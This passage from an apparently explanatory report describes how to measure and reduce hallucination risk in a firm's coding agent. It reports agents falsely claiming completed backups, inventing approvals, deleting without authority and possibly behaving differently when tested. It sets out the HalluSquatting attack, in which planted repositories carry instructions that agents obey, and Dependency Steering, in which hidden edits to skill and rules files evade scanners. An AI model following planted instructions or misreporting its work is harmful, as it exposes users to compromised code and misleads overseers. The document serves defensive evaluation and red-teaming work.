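A mistake let Churilov study how often people register invented names. The list of names that all five models invent was sent privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day it was also put in a public repository, where it stayed until November. If publication attracts attackers, people should have registered more of these names than of the invented names that were never published.

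As far as the data can show, published names were not registered more often than unpublished ones. Within about six months, somebody had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, about 1% of each group. In the main comparison, which used only names of similar length and frequency, none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished names had been registered. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to 2.5 points higher.

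This offers only limited reassurance. Churilov calculated that the study was likely to detect an effect only if publication raised registrations from 1% to about 10.5% or more. The archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. Most of the 25 registrations are hard to interpret because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the packages, and defenders sometimes reserve names too. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed.

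The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed as malware. Thirteen of these names are on npm, which now holds them with its own placeholders. Socket judged a similar placeholder in the earlier list to be unexploitable, so these thirteen are probably less dangerous than the ten on PyPI.

Attackers also cannot publish packages under four of the 104 shared names, because those names are in a part of npm that belongs to the Ember project. Another 54 (52%) differ from a real package's name by a single character, so a registry's ban on similar names might block some of them. In 2024, only 13% of names looked like misspellings.

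The 1% is an average over all names, but an attacker will pick the few that recur, so the firm would be wrong to estimate its risk by multiplying its ten invented names a day by 1%.

### Testing what an agent does

When testing an agent, the tester should count its actions from logs, not from the agent's own account. Suppose the firm wants to know how often its agent falsely reports a finished backup. It writes 200 tasks that require one. In 100 of them, the backup works. In the rest, it can't finish because the file is missing, the storage is full, the agent has no permission, or the surrounding software cancels one of several commands running at the same time. A program then compares the agent's final message with the backup log. If the agent reported success but the log shows no completed backup, the agent has failed the task.

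The firm needs the 100 working tasks because an agent that always reported failure would otherwise get a perfect score. The tester should also check what the agent received. If a broken backup tool returned a success message, the agent's report was false, but the firm needs to repair the tool before blaming the model.

A similar test measures how often an agent invents approvals. The tester gives the agent a task that requires a deletion, and the approval system holds a valid approval, an expired one, one for a different table, or none. The tester counts how often the agent attempts the deletion without a valid approval and, separately, how often it falsely claims to have one. The counts are separate because an agent that deletes without claiming approval has exceeded its authority but may not have hallucinated.

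Some developers publish results of tests like these in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic has a category called input hallucination. It includes inventing the contents of a file and pretending to have a tool that isn't there. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these results:

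| Model | No hallucination when a tool was missing | No hallucination when an attachment or other text was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | – |

The older models often wrote out a tool call and a made-up result, as if a database or command line had produced it. In the firm's system, such a result could lead directly to a deletion.

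The remaining 15.2% for Mythos Preview applies only to requests for a missing tool, because every prompt in that part of the test asked for one. To estimate failures in ordinary work, the firm has to multiply that rate by how often a requested tool is unavailable. If this happens in one request out of 500, the agent will face it ten times a day. At 15.2%, it would invent a result about 1.5 times a day, and at the 74% implied for Opus 4.6, more than seven times. Fixing whatever makes the tool unavailable would reduce either number without switching models.

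Anthropic also measures false summaries of coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post interpreting the two models' system card, reports a dishonest summary rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that misreported two-thirds of its everyday jobs would be close to useless, so the test presumably focuses on difficult cases. Neither percentage shows how often a developer would receive a false summary.

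OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's overview doesn't give the number of flags, so a customer cannot calculate a rate from it. Misaligned behaviour is also a wider category than hallucination.

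OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The firm can reduce this problem by giving its test database realistic table names and a realistic amount of data. A table called "fake_orders_for_test" would reveal the test, and it would also make the statement "this is a test copy" true.

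### Why general accuracy scores are a poor substitute

The firm can't replace this work by choosing the model with the best score on a benchmark of factual questions, because such a score does not measure the failure that concerns the firm. The summary of the Mythos Preview card lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best earlier model on the factual benchmark SimpleQA Verified, with about 46% correct. But Opus 4.6 hallucinated more often than the older Opus 4.5 when a tool was missing. Recalling facts and admitting that a tool is missing seem to be different skills.

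Coding benchmarks come closer to measuring how often models invent packages. Krishna and colleagues found that models with higher scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, tended to invent fewer packages. The correlation was −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and they suggest using such benchmarks as a quick guide to the risk. But on MBPP, a similar benchmark, the correlation was only −0.29. The HumanEval pattern also has exceptions. For example, the larger of two Llama 3.1 models scored higher than the smaller (80.5% against 72.6%) but invented packages more often (in 22.8% of answers against 15.2%). The firm could reasonably use HumanEval to shortlist models, but not to estimate how often a model will invent packages.

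Even a perfect measure of accuracy would leave out what the agent has permission to do.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of practical size but still matter over a year of use. The firm's agent will handle about 1.8 million requests a year, and deleting the live orders table even once would be serious. As the formula for detection probability showed, a test that finds no failures can only give an upper limit on the failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast rare failures from a small test.

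The method estimates each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the request causes the failure, instead of recording only whether it did so once. One way to estimate this is to run the request many times and count the failures. Most requests will have a probability near zero, but a few will have a much higher one, and those few account for much of the risk. The method measures how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases, and assumes that they will continue to grow in the same way.

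Suppose the firm tests 1,000 requests. The most dangerous 1% each fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, and the single worst fails once in 100. The natural logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9 and that of 0.01 is −4.6. So when the firm looks at requests that are ten times rarer, the logarithm moves a third of the way towards zero. If it continues to do so, the forecast is:

| How rare the request is | Chance of failure on each attempt | Source |
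|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

Over 20 days, or 100,000 requests, the firm should expect to receive a request with about a one-in-eight chance of failing, although no request in the test had a chance close to that. The real method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities rather than to just two points. For each probability p, it calculates the score −ln(−ln p) and plots it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line at the highest failure probabilities.

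The firm may also want the chance that at least one request fails when each runs once. If the requests have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk across many requests can be high even when no single request is particularly dangerous, because small probabilities can add up.

They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests' scores underestimated the worst case much more often. Forecasts of the overall risk based on 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average, which is accurate enough to tell a yearly problem from a daily one but not a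 monthly one from a weekly one.

Jones and colleagues did not test hallucinations, but they got good results on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, which suggests that the method is not limited to dangerous instructions. The firm hardly needs the method for package names, because many requests produce the same invented name every time. It would be more useful for rare and damaging actions, such as deleting a live table.

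One obstacle is that the firm has to run the same request several thousand times to detect a failure with a probability of one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most experiments by reading the probability of a particular output directly from the model. A customer of an online service often can't do that, and a deletion that follows a dozen tool calls has no single output whose probability could be read. To save effort, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on requests that show no sign of being among the most dangerous.

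The forecast is also based on only ten requests, so another sample could give a noticeably different line. In the paper's experiments, use was at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but if the firm tests 1,000 requests, a year of use will be 1,800 times larger.

The most serious limitation is that the method assumes future requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt their requests and that users find new uses for a model. A new model version or a new tool would also make the old forecast unreliable. Suppose the agent mistakes the live table for a test copy only when the database connection drops halfway through a task. If the connection never dropped that way during the test, even the ten most dangerous requests won't reveal the problem, and the line through them will make the forecast much too low.

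## Red-teaming with ordinary and hostile requests

If the agent mistakes the live orders table for a test copy only when the database connection drops mid-task, a fixed set of tasks may never reveal the error. A red team searches for the conditions under which a false output does damage, and could find this error by deliberately cutting the connection. It can change any condition, including the wording of the request, the model, the files the agent reads and the state of the systems it uses.

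Because of this freedom, a red team's success rate does not show how often the failure happens in everyday use. Suppose the team tries 30 other situations before it thinks of cutting the connection, and the agent then misidentifies the table in 12 of 20 runs. That 60% failure rate applies only to tasks that lose their connection. If one request in 10,000 loses its connection, the firm's 5,000 daily requests would produce about two such mistakes a week. The red team finds the condition and measures the 60%, but the firm has to get the one-in-10,000 figure from its own connection logs.

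### From an ordinary request to a harmless test

The team should start with an action that would matter if it went wrong. For the firm's agent, cloning a repository is a good choice, because nothing checks the address and the agent may run what it downloads. The team then collects ordinary requests that lead to this action. Developers tend to remember a project's name but not the account that hosts it, so many will ask the agent to clone the project by name. Next, the team varies the wording, the project and the model, one at a time where it can, to learn which of them matters.

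A wrong address in a model's answer may do no harm, because the agent might look the project up before cloning it or ask the developer. The team therefore has to repeat the promising requests in the real application, with the tools and permissions that developers use, and record every tool call. To confirm the effect, it puts a harmless stand-in where the attacker's code would be, such as a script that writes one line to a log. The team then writes a report that lets somebody else repeat the test and see what the test did not cover.

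### HalluSquatting

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale test of this kind. Kovacs was describing these experiments when he reported that researchers had run code through popular AI assistants. In an adversarial HalluSquatting attack, as the paper calls it, the attacker finds repositories that are popular that week, asks models to clone them and notes which wrong addresses recur. The attacker then registers one of those addresses and fills the repository with instructions for agents. When a victim's agent hallucinates the same address, it fetches those files, and the instructions in them act as a prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to send victims anything, and one registered address could catch many of them.

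The study included over 14,000 runs. In the largest part, the researchers asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model and repository. Ten of the repositories were from 2025 and on GitHub's trending list. The other five were from 2013 to 2018 and among the best known on the site. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent repositories and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, the model never gave the right owner.

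In 27% of the runs on recent repositories, the model named an account that did not exist, so anyone could have registered it. In many other answers, it named an existing account with no connection to the project, so the agent might fetch unrelated code.

The wrong answers were also easy to predict. In 12 of the 60 pairings, a single address accounted for at least 90% of the answers. Models from all three companies often gave the project's name as its owner's name, so an attacker could guess the address without querying a model. The project's maintainers can also guess it and claim the account first.

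### Search and wording

Whether a wrong address reached the clone command depended heavily on web search. Spira and colleagues tried three models with nine wordings in 1,500 runs of Cursor CLI, the command-line version of a coding assistant. Of the 1,381 runs that produced an address, 939 included a web search first, and the address was correct in 93.4% of them. Without a search, 99.1% of the addresses were wrong.

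The agent chose when to search, so differences between models or projects could explain some of this gap. But in a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong owner every time it did not search and never when it did, which suggests that searching explains most of the gap.

The wording of the request changed how often each model searched. The percentages below come from 100 runs each, spread over five repositories.

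| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| "Print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

A tester who typed only "clone X" would have judged Gemini fairly safe and Claude dangerous. But when the request was for a shell command, Gemini was far less safe than Claude. None of the nine wordings was safe with every model.

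The application running the model also affects the error rate. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in only about 15% of 500 runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. In Cursor CLI, four of the six models searched much more often and were wrong in 1.5% to 8% of cases. The firm therefore can't judge its agent by testing the model alone, because such tests would have missed how much search helped in Cursor CLI and how rarely Gemini CLI used it.

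Searching does not guarantee the right answer. One project's name collided with another's, and Gemini 3 Flash got the first project's owner wrong in 55% of runs with the request "clone X", even though it searched every time. An attacker could also try to get a fake copy of a project into the search results.

### Running the code

To test whole applications, Spira and colleagues registered the address that models most often invented for one popular project. They then asked six coding assistants to clone the project, 20 times in each setting. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant fetched their repository and carried out the instructions in it. Success rates ranged from 20% to 65%. Some assistants read and followed the instructions straight after cloning, without further input from the user. Others did so only after a harmless follow-up question about how to run the project.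 No assistant refused because of what the files contained.

The two stages failed at different rates. Windsurf fetched the planted repository in all 20 runs and ran its script in 13. Copilot Chat fetched it in only seven runs but ran the script in all seven. Copilot Chat was therefore protected only when it didn't fetch the repository, which a developer could not tell from its overall failure rate of 35%.

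The researchers also tested three personal assistants that install skills from ClawHub, a public store with more than 56,000 of them. Success ranged from 40% to 100%, with ten trials in each setting. This time the cause was that the assistants dropped a word from the skill's name or turned its displayed title into an identifier that did not exist. One of the skills had 212,000 installs, yet none of 40 attempts across four models installed the right one, and 38 produced the same unregistered identifier. A model that knew more about popular software might not have done better. The researchers attribute the errors to the store's own installation guide, which uses the word "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as filler and drop it from names.

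### What these rates support

The 92.4% is close to a worst case. The researchers picked recent repositories, most of which the models could not have seen in training, and several skills whose names looked likely to cause errors. A firm whose developers mostly clone long-established projects should expect a rate much nearer to 0.9%. But an attacker would also choose recent projects, so the high figure is a fair guide to the rate for a well-chosen target.

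To turn it into a daily rate, the firm needs facts about its own use. Suppose its developers clone 200 repositories a day by name alone, 20 of them too new for the model to know, and the agent skips the search for five of those 20. The agent would give the wrong owner for nearly all five. If anyone could register about the same share of those wrong owners as in the study, the agent would produce one or two dangerous addresses a day.

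The samples behind the end-to-end results are small. By the Wilson formula, four successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from 8% to 42%, and 13 in 20 with 43% to 82%. Even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. All the trials on coding assistants also used the same project. The results show that the attack works on several products, but they aren't enough to rank those products.

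The figures for personal assistants also combine two tests. The researchers measured how often an assistant fetched a harmless copy of the skill, then put the hostile instructions into a copy on their own machine and measured how often the assistant obeyed them. The overall rate is the product of the two results. It leaves out the store's malware checks, which might have blocked the skill before anyone could install it. The researchers acknowledge this, but point to other work in which simple techniques got past such checks.

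Finally, both the models and the applications have newer versions. A newer model's training data probably includes the popular projects of 2025 but not those that appeared after it was trained. Repeating the test with this month's trending projects would therefore be more informative than rerunning the old list.

### Harmless stand-ins

An ethics board approved the experiments. The researchers published working copies of real skills under invented identifiers, so a stranger who installed one by mistake still got the skill they had asked for. They removed these copies after the study. They made the planted repository private between tests and later deleted it. For most of the command-line runs, they recorded the agent's intended tool calls without executing them, which was enough to show which address it would have used.

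The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers changed the public repository. The results section describes briefly putting the hostile instructions in the public copy, but the ethics section says that the researchers changed only the files they had already downloaded. Other testers should change only the downloaded files so that nobody else can receive the instructions. The firm can avoid the problem altogether by redirecting the invented address to a server on its test network.

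### How the companies replied

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and projects involved and published the replies, which date from February to May 2026. Most recipients declined to treat the findings as a vulnerability.

GitHub replied that people are supposed to be able to create repositories under unused names and that the risk comes from models and agents. Cursor classed the problem as prompt injection, which its bounty excludes, and compared it to asking the assistant to clone an untrusted repository. OpenAI ruled the report out because it concerned the content of model responses. Anthropic rejected it under the two exclusions in its policy that seemed to cover this case, hallucination and dependency hijacking. It suggested another address for research on model behaviour, but no reply had come from there when the paper was written. OpenClaw said that its security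 policy treats whatever a user chooses to install as trusted. NanoClaw, which runs each agent in an isolated container, said that the stolen data and commands had stayed inside the container, as intended.

Most of these replies are reasonable given their assumptions, but Cursor's and OpenClaw's overlook that the user did not choose to install untrusted code. The user asked for a well-known project, and the assistant substituted a different one. Together, the replies leave the risk with the user, who is least likely to notice the substitution.

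A few replies were more constructive. Google filed a bug with the product team but didn't promise a fix. Cline said it would consider warnings or guardrails. ClawHub agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk, but pointed out that an attacker would also have to get past its security reviews. It was considering reserving high-risk names and making assistants check a skill's details before installing it.

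### Fixing the address problem

Spira and colleagues recommend that developers build the search into the tool that fetches repositories, so that the model can't skip it. Their results support this, except where two projects share a name. They also suggest that hosting sites reserve the addresses models are likely to invent, or stop anyone from reusing an existing repository's name. Banning reuse looks impractical on GitHub, because contributors routinely copy a project to their own account under the same name and many unrelated projects share short names.

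The firm can do better because it needs far fewer repositories than GitHub hosts. It could keep a list of approved projects and their full addresses, and have the agent clone only from that list. For anything else, the agent could show the developer the owner's name, the account's age and the project's official website, and wait for confirmation. The agent should also open new repositories in an isolated environment that holds no passwords. NanoClaw's reply is a reminder that isolation protects the rest of the machine but not the data inside the container.

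### When an attacker plants the package

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Dependency Steering, in which the attacker makes a model's mistake more likely rather than waiting for it as in HalluSquatting. The attacker edits a skill, rules file or project template that developers share, so that an agent that loads it tends to suggest the attacker's package. A developer who asks for ordinary code then gets a program that depends on that package.

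They measure the attack with a targeted hallucination rate. For a set Q of ordinary coding tasks and an attacker's package P, it is

(1/|Q|) × the sum, over all tasks q in Q, of the probability that P appears among the packages in the agent's output for q

If a tester runs 100 tasks ten times each and P appears in 230 of the 1,000 outputs, the rate is 23%. This rate is not comparable to an ordinary package hallucination rate, which counts any name that does not exist rather than a single name chosen in advance.

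An instruction to always install a certain package would be easy to spot, so Liu and colleagues used an automated search for edits that fit the skill's apparent purpose. The search heavily penalizes any edit that contains the package's name in plain text, so a reviewer checking the file for unfamiliar names may find nothing. They report high targeted rates, and the skill scanners and AI auditors they tried struggled to detect the edits. The models they name, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, are older open ones, so a current commercial agent may not be as easy to steer. The experiments also stop at the generated code, so they do not show how often an agent would install the package.

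This attack lies between hallucination and prompt injection. The agent does the job the user asked for, but the attacker's text corrupts one detail of the answer, the package name. In an ordinary hallucination the model invents the name unaided, and in a prompt injection the attacker's text often gives it a new task, such as sending out a password. Researchers disagree about the label. Liu and colleagues distinguish their attack from injection into a single conversation, because the agent treats the edited file as trusted guidance and loads it again for later tasks. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) uses both terms in its title and describes PackHallu, a program that repeatedly alters and selects malicious text to hide in coding instructions.

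A successful attack would normally count as a security failure caused by hallucination under the three questions used to classify false outputs. The agent presents the attacker's package as a suitable library when it isn't one, and a correct recommendation would have prevented the loss. But the firm should keep results from planted files separate from its ordinary hallucination rate, because those results depend on whether somebody has tampered with a file.

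To test a new skill, the red team can run the same 200 ordinary tasks with and without it and compare the packages the agent chooses. A legitimate skill will also change some choices, often by design, so a person has to review the differences. The test would also catch a package name that a model invented when it wrote the skill, as happened with react-codeshift. An existence check won't stop the attack, but a list of approved packages will, as long as whoever approves new packages doesn't rely on the same skill for advice.

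### Letting a program search

A person writing test prompts by hand soon runs out of new ways to ask for a PDF library. Fuzzing, an established software testing technique, uses a program to generate many inputs and watch for failures. HFuzzer, which Yukai Zhao and three colleagues presented in 2025, uses fuzzing to find Python packages that models invent. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that HFuzzer found more distinct invented packages, and produced more varied tasks, than an earlier tool called GPTFuzzer-A.

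Counting distinct names makes sense for a search because the firm learns more from a thousand tasks that uncover 50 different invented packages than from a thousand that all lead to the same one. The count is not a failure rate, because the program keeps looking for tasks that cause trouble.

Automated search works well for invented package names because a program can look them up. Invented approvals are harder to search for, but a model could write hundreds of variations on the firm's deletion tasks, and a program could then generate more like those that caused a failure. If a second model has to judge whether the agent's message claimed an approval, somebody should read a sample of its decisions, because otherwise the second model's mistakes will look like the agent's.

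An automated search can also find only what its checker recognises. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, point out that programs that search for offensive output rely on classifiers trained on existing examples, which cover only some kinds of offence. Similarly, a search that checks only package names would miss a web service address that the agent invented.

### The case against red-teaming

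Feffer and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found little agreement about what the work should include. Some teams investigated a specific danger, while others looked for harmful behaviour in general. Crowdworkers with limited time sometimes kept returning to a topic that gave easy results and avoided harder ones. Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of their findings, and none disclosed its full cost. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The researchers conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater".

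They object to a company saying that it has red-teamed a product without saying what the team looked for. They do not conclude that companies should stop the practice. In each of the six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates mean very little, because the rates measure different things. One team may count an attack as successful if any of 20 attempts works, while another allows only one attempt. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the first team would report 64% and the second 5% for the same system. Rates also depend on which attacks the team tries and who judges the result. A comparison is sound only if the two rates describe comparable quantities and each team measures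 its own accurately.

HalluSquatting's success rates were 20% to 65% for coding assistants and 40% to 100% for personal assistants. The higher rates do not show that personal assistants are less secure, because the two groups faced different targets and their mistakes had different causes.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts these criticisms but rejects the view that safety tests are nearly worthless. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, calculates how strongly a test result should change someone's mind. If the firm wants to know whether a failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a run of 520 independent requests without a failure is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is very weak evidence.

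The same reasoning shows when one skilled attack is more informative than many requests. Suppose the firm has repaired its agent and the red team repeats an attack that would succeed 90% of the time if the repair had failed and 10% if it had worked. An unsuccessful attempt is then nine times as likely if the repair worked as if it failed, and two independent unsuccessful attempts are 81 times as likely. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of requests testing for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to match the single attempt. But if the attack succeeds 90% of the time whether or not the repair worked, the firm learns nothing about the repair from an unsuccessful attempt.

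This calculation is a useful reply to the claim that red-teaming proves nothing, but only a partial reply to Feffer and colleagues. Someone has to estimate both success rates, and the 90% and 10% are illustrative. The calculation also cannot reveal a danger that the team never thought to test.

### What a usable report contains

Feffer and colleagues list questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. The table adapts these questions to the repository test and adds the details that Chouldechova and colleagues require for a comparison. The example figures are invented.

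| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The system tested | Versions of the agent and model, standing instructions, tools and permissions |
| What the attacker controls | One public repository, but not the developer's request |
| What counts as success | The stand-in script writes its line to the log |
| Team and resources | Three people for five days, with access to all logs |
| Number of attempts | 20 projects, five wordings and 20 runs of each, or 2,000 runs |
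| Results at each stage | 300 wrong addresses, 180 clones of the stand-in, 60 runs of its script |
| Conditions that mattered | New projects, when the agent did not search |
| What the team did not test | Skills, planted rules files and addresses of web services |
| Repair and retest | An approved address list, retested with the old requests and some new ones |

The entry on what the team did not test is easy to leave out, but without it a release manager may assume that the agent's skills are safe because the report doesn't mention them. The results by stage also matter. In this example, the script ran in 3% of all runs but in a third of those that cloned the stand-in, so a release manager who saw only the 3% would underestimate how often the script runs once the agent has the wrong files.

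The new requests in the retest should come from somebody who knows how the repair works and is trying to get around it. If the team just repeats its old requests, the firm may learn only that the agent now handles those 20 projects correctly.

The firm should not publish the invented addresses that are still unregistered, since anyone could register them. Its security team needs the complete list, with the request and model that produced each address and the date it was produced.

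## Monitoring a system in use

After release, developers will send the agent requests that neither the evaluation nor the red team tried, and the registries and websites it relies on will keep changing. The firm can check the text the agent writes, the actions it is about to take, and what outsiders do with the names it has invented. Checks on text cover the widest range of false statements but are the least reliable.

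### Looking for disagreement between answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A model that lacks a fact will often give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. The method turns this into a score:

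1. Send the model the same request several times, say ten, at a temperature that lets the answers vary.
2. Have a second model judge, for each pair of answers, whether each implies the other. If so, put them in one group. "Anna maintains it" and "the maintainer is Anna" then count as the same answer.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).
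5. Flag the answer if H is above a threshold chosen on questions with known answers.

Suppose a developer asks which account hosts a project. If five of ten answers name one account, three name a second and two name a third, H is 1.03. H is 2.30 if all ten differ and zero if all ten agree.

A score of zero shows only that the model gives the same answer each time. The invented package names that came back in all ten of Spracklen and colleagues' reruns would score zero, and so would a correct name that the model gives every time. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because it would flag correct answers as well. The method therefore works worst on the invented names that attackers have most reason to register.

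Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. With ten samples for each of its 5,000 daily requests, the firm would run 50,000 generations a day, plus the comparisons. The software must not carry out tool calls in the extra samples. The firm should probably reserve the method for advice that has no record to check against, such as an explanation of how an access setting works.

### Reading the model's activations

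While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the output is false. A simple probe calculates

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·a is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. Developers choose w and b by training the probe on answers already labelled true or false. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic entropy probes*, instead train the probe to predict semantic entropy, so that a single answer is enough to produce a score.

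A probe adds very little computation and can run while the model is generating text, so the software could stop a tool call before sending it. A probe trained on true and false labels might also catch an invented name that the model repeats every time, if the activations differ from those for a real name. A probe trained on semantic entropy is less likely to catch it, because repeated answers are scored as more reliable in its training data.

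The main obstacle to using a probe is access to the model's activations, which customers of an online service usually lack. A firm that runs its own model has that access, but it needs labelled examples from its own kind of work and has to retrain the probe when it changes the model. A probe can also learn to detect something other than falsehood. If most of the false examples in its training data involve new projects, it may flag every new project.

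### Comparing the text with its sources

A source check splits an answer into separate claims and compares each with the material the agent received. A program can make the comparison when the source is structured. It can check "backup finished" by looking for a completed job in the backup log, and "this is a test copy" by reading the environment label on the database. When the source is prose, such as a manual, a second model has to judge whether a passage supports the claim, and that model also makes mistakes.

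This check works even if the agent repeats the same false statement every time, because the log doesn't change with the agent's answer. It is the best text check for faithfulness errors, but it can't show that the source is right. Eriksen found a manual that told users to run a package nobody had published. An agent that quoted that manual would pass the check, as would one that quoted a line an attacker had planted in a document. The firm should therefore accept each kind of claim only from a suitable source. An approval, for example, should count only if it comes from the approval system, however many documents mention one.

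### How many alerts are right

Even a good detector can overwhelm the firm with false alarms. Suppose 0.5% of the 5,000 daily requests, or 25, lead to a bad output. A detector that catches 90% of them raises an average of 22.5 correct alerts a day. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 4,975 requests, it raises about 249 false alarms. Only about 8% of the roughly 271 daily alerts would then be correct, and checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 22 hours.

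In general, if a share r of requests is bad and the detector catches a share c of those while wrongly flagging a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are right is

cr / (cr + f(1 − r))

When r is small, the share of correct alerts depends far more on f than on c. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would bring that share only to about 9%. The table shows two changes that help more. Its last row assumes that all 25 bad outputs occur among 1,000 requests that lead to an install, a download or a deletion.

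| Detector | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share right | Bad outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 22.5 | 249 | 8% | 2.5 |
| Stricter threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 15 | 25 | 38% | 10 |
| First detector, used only on the 1,000 risky requests | 22.5 | 49 | 32% | 2.5 |

Checking only the risky requests seems better, because it misses no more bad outputs than before. It would still miss dangerous advice that an agent gives in plain text, as in the Meta incident.

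False alarms also make reviewers less attentive. When eleven out of twelve alerts are wrong, a reviewer will soon start closing them unread, and the actual catch rate will fall below 90%.

The firm also cannot easily measure how many bad outputs the detector misses. With the first detector, about 4,729 requests a day go unflagged and 2.5 of them are bad, so somebody would have to read roughly 1,900 to find one. It is quicker to test the detector on outputs already known to be false and count how many it catches. These should include false claims that the model repeats consistently, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

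### Checking an action before it happens

An install command names an exact package and a deletion names an exact table, so a program can check either against records without judging whether a paragraph is true. The program can also block the action, which is more useful than an alert that somebody reads an hour later.

The simplest check is whether a package exists, but it would approve all four of the names from *Names Can Hurt* that Schipper looked up on 2 September 2026:

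| Name on PyPI | What the registry holds | What the developer probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| tabula | A text table formatter, last released in November 2012 | tabula-py, which extracts tables from PDFs |
| haystack | A tool for searching data structures in memory, last released in July 2017 | haystack-ai, a framework for applications that use language models |
| faiss | A single release from April 2019 | faiss-cpu |
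| pil | A long-dormant package | pillow |

None of these is known to be malicious, but an agent that installed one would get the wrong software.

The check can also reject correct code. One cause is the mismatch between import and package names that also distorted some published counts. In npm's Ember project, for example, developers import some components by names that have no registry entry, because another package supplies them. Unpublished code can cause false alarms too. Schipper's records for August 2026 show that his agents proposed 121 installs covering 34 distinct packages, and the only name missing from the registries was a tool he had written himself and never published. An early version of his script also picked three ordinary words out of the agents' prose, and all three wrongly passed because the registries had packages with those names. Thirty-four names from one developer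 are too few to estimate an error rate, but both kinds of error turned up within a month.

### Owner, age and purpose

*Names Can Hurt* adds a classifier that examines packages that do exist. It uses ten features, but the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub project provide 82% of its signal. A handwritten rule based on two features did equally well. The check therefore takes little compute, but it is also easy to evade, since an attacker could add a second maintainer and a GitHub link within minutes.

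*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that instead uses a package's age, number of releases, author and summary to estimate the probability that the package is hallucinated. The firm could block a package at 90%, ask a developer about it at 30% and allow the rest. The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. On realistic coding tasks, the models invented almost no packages. On requests about obscure or invented libraries, the extra checks raised ten flags that an existence check would not have raised.

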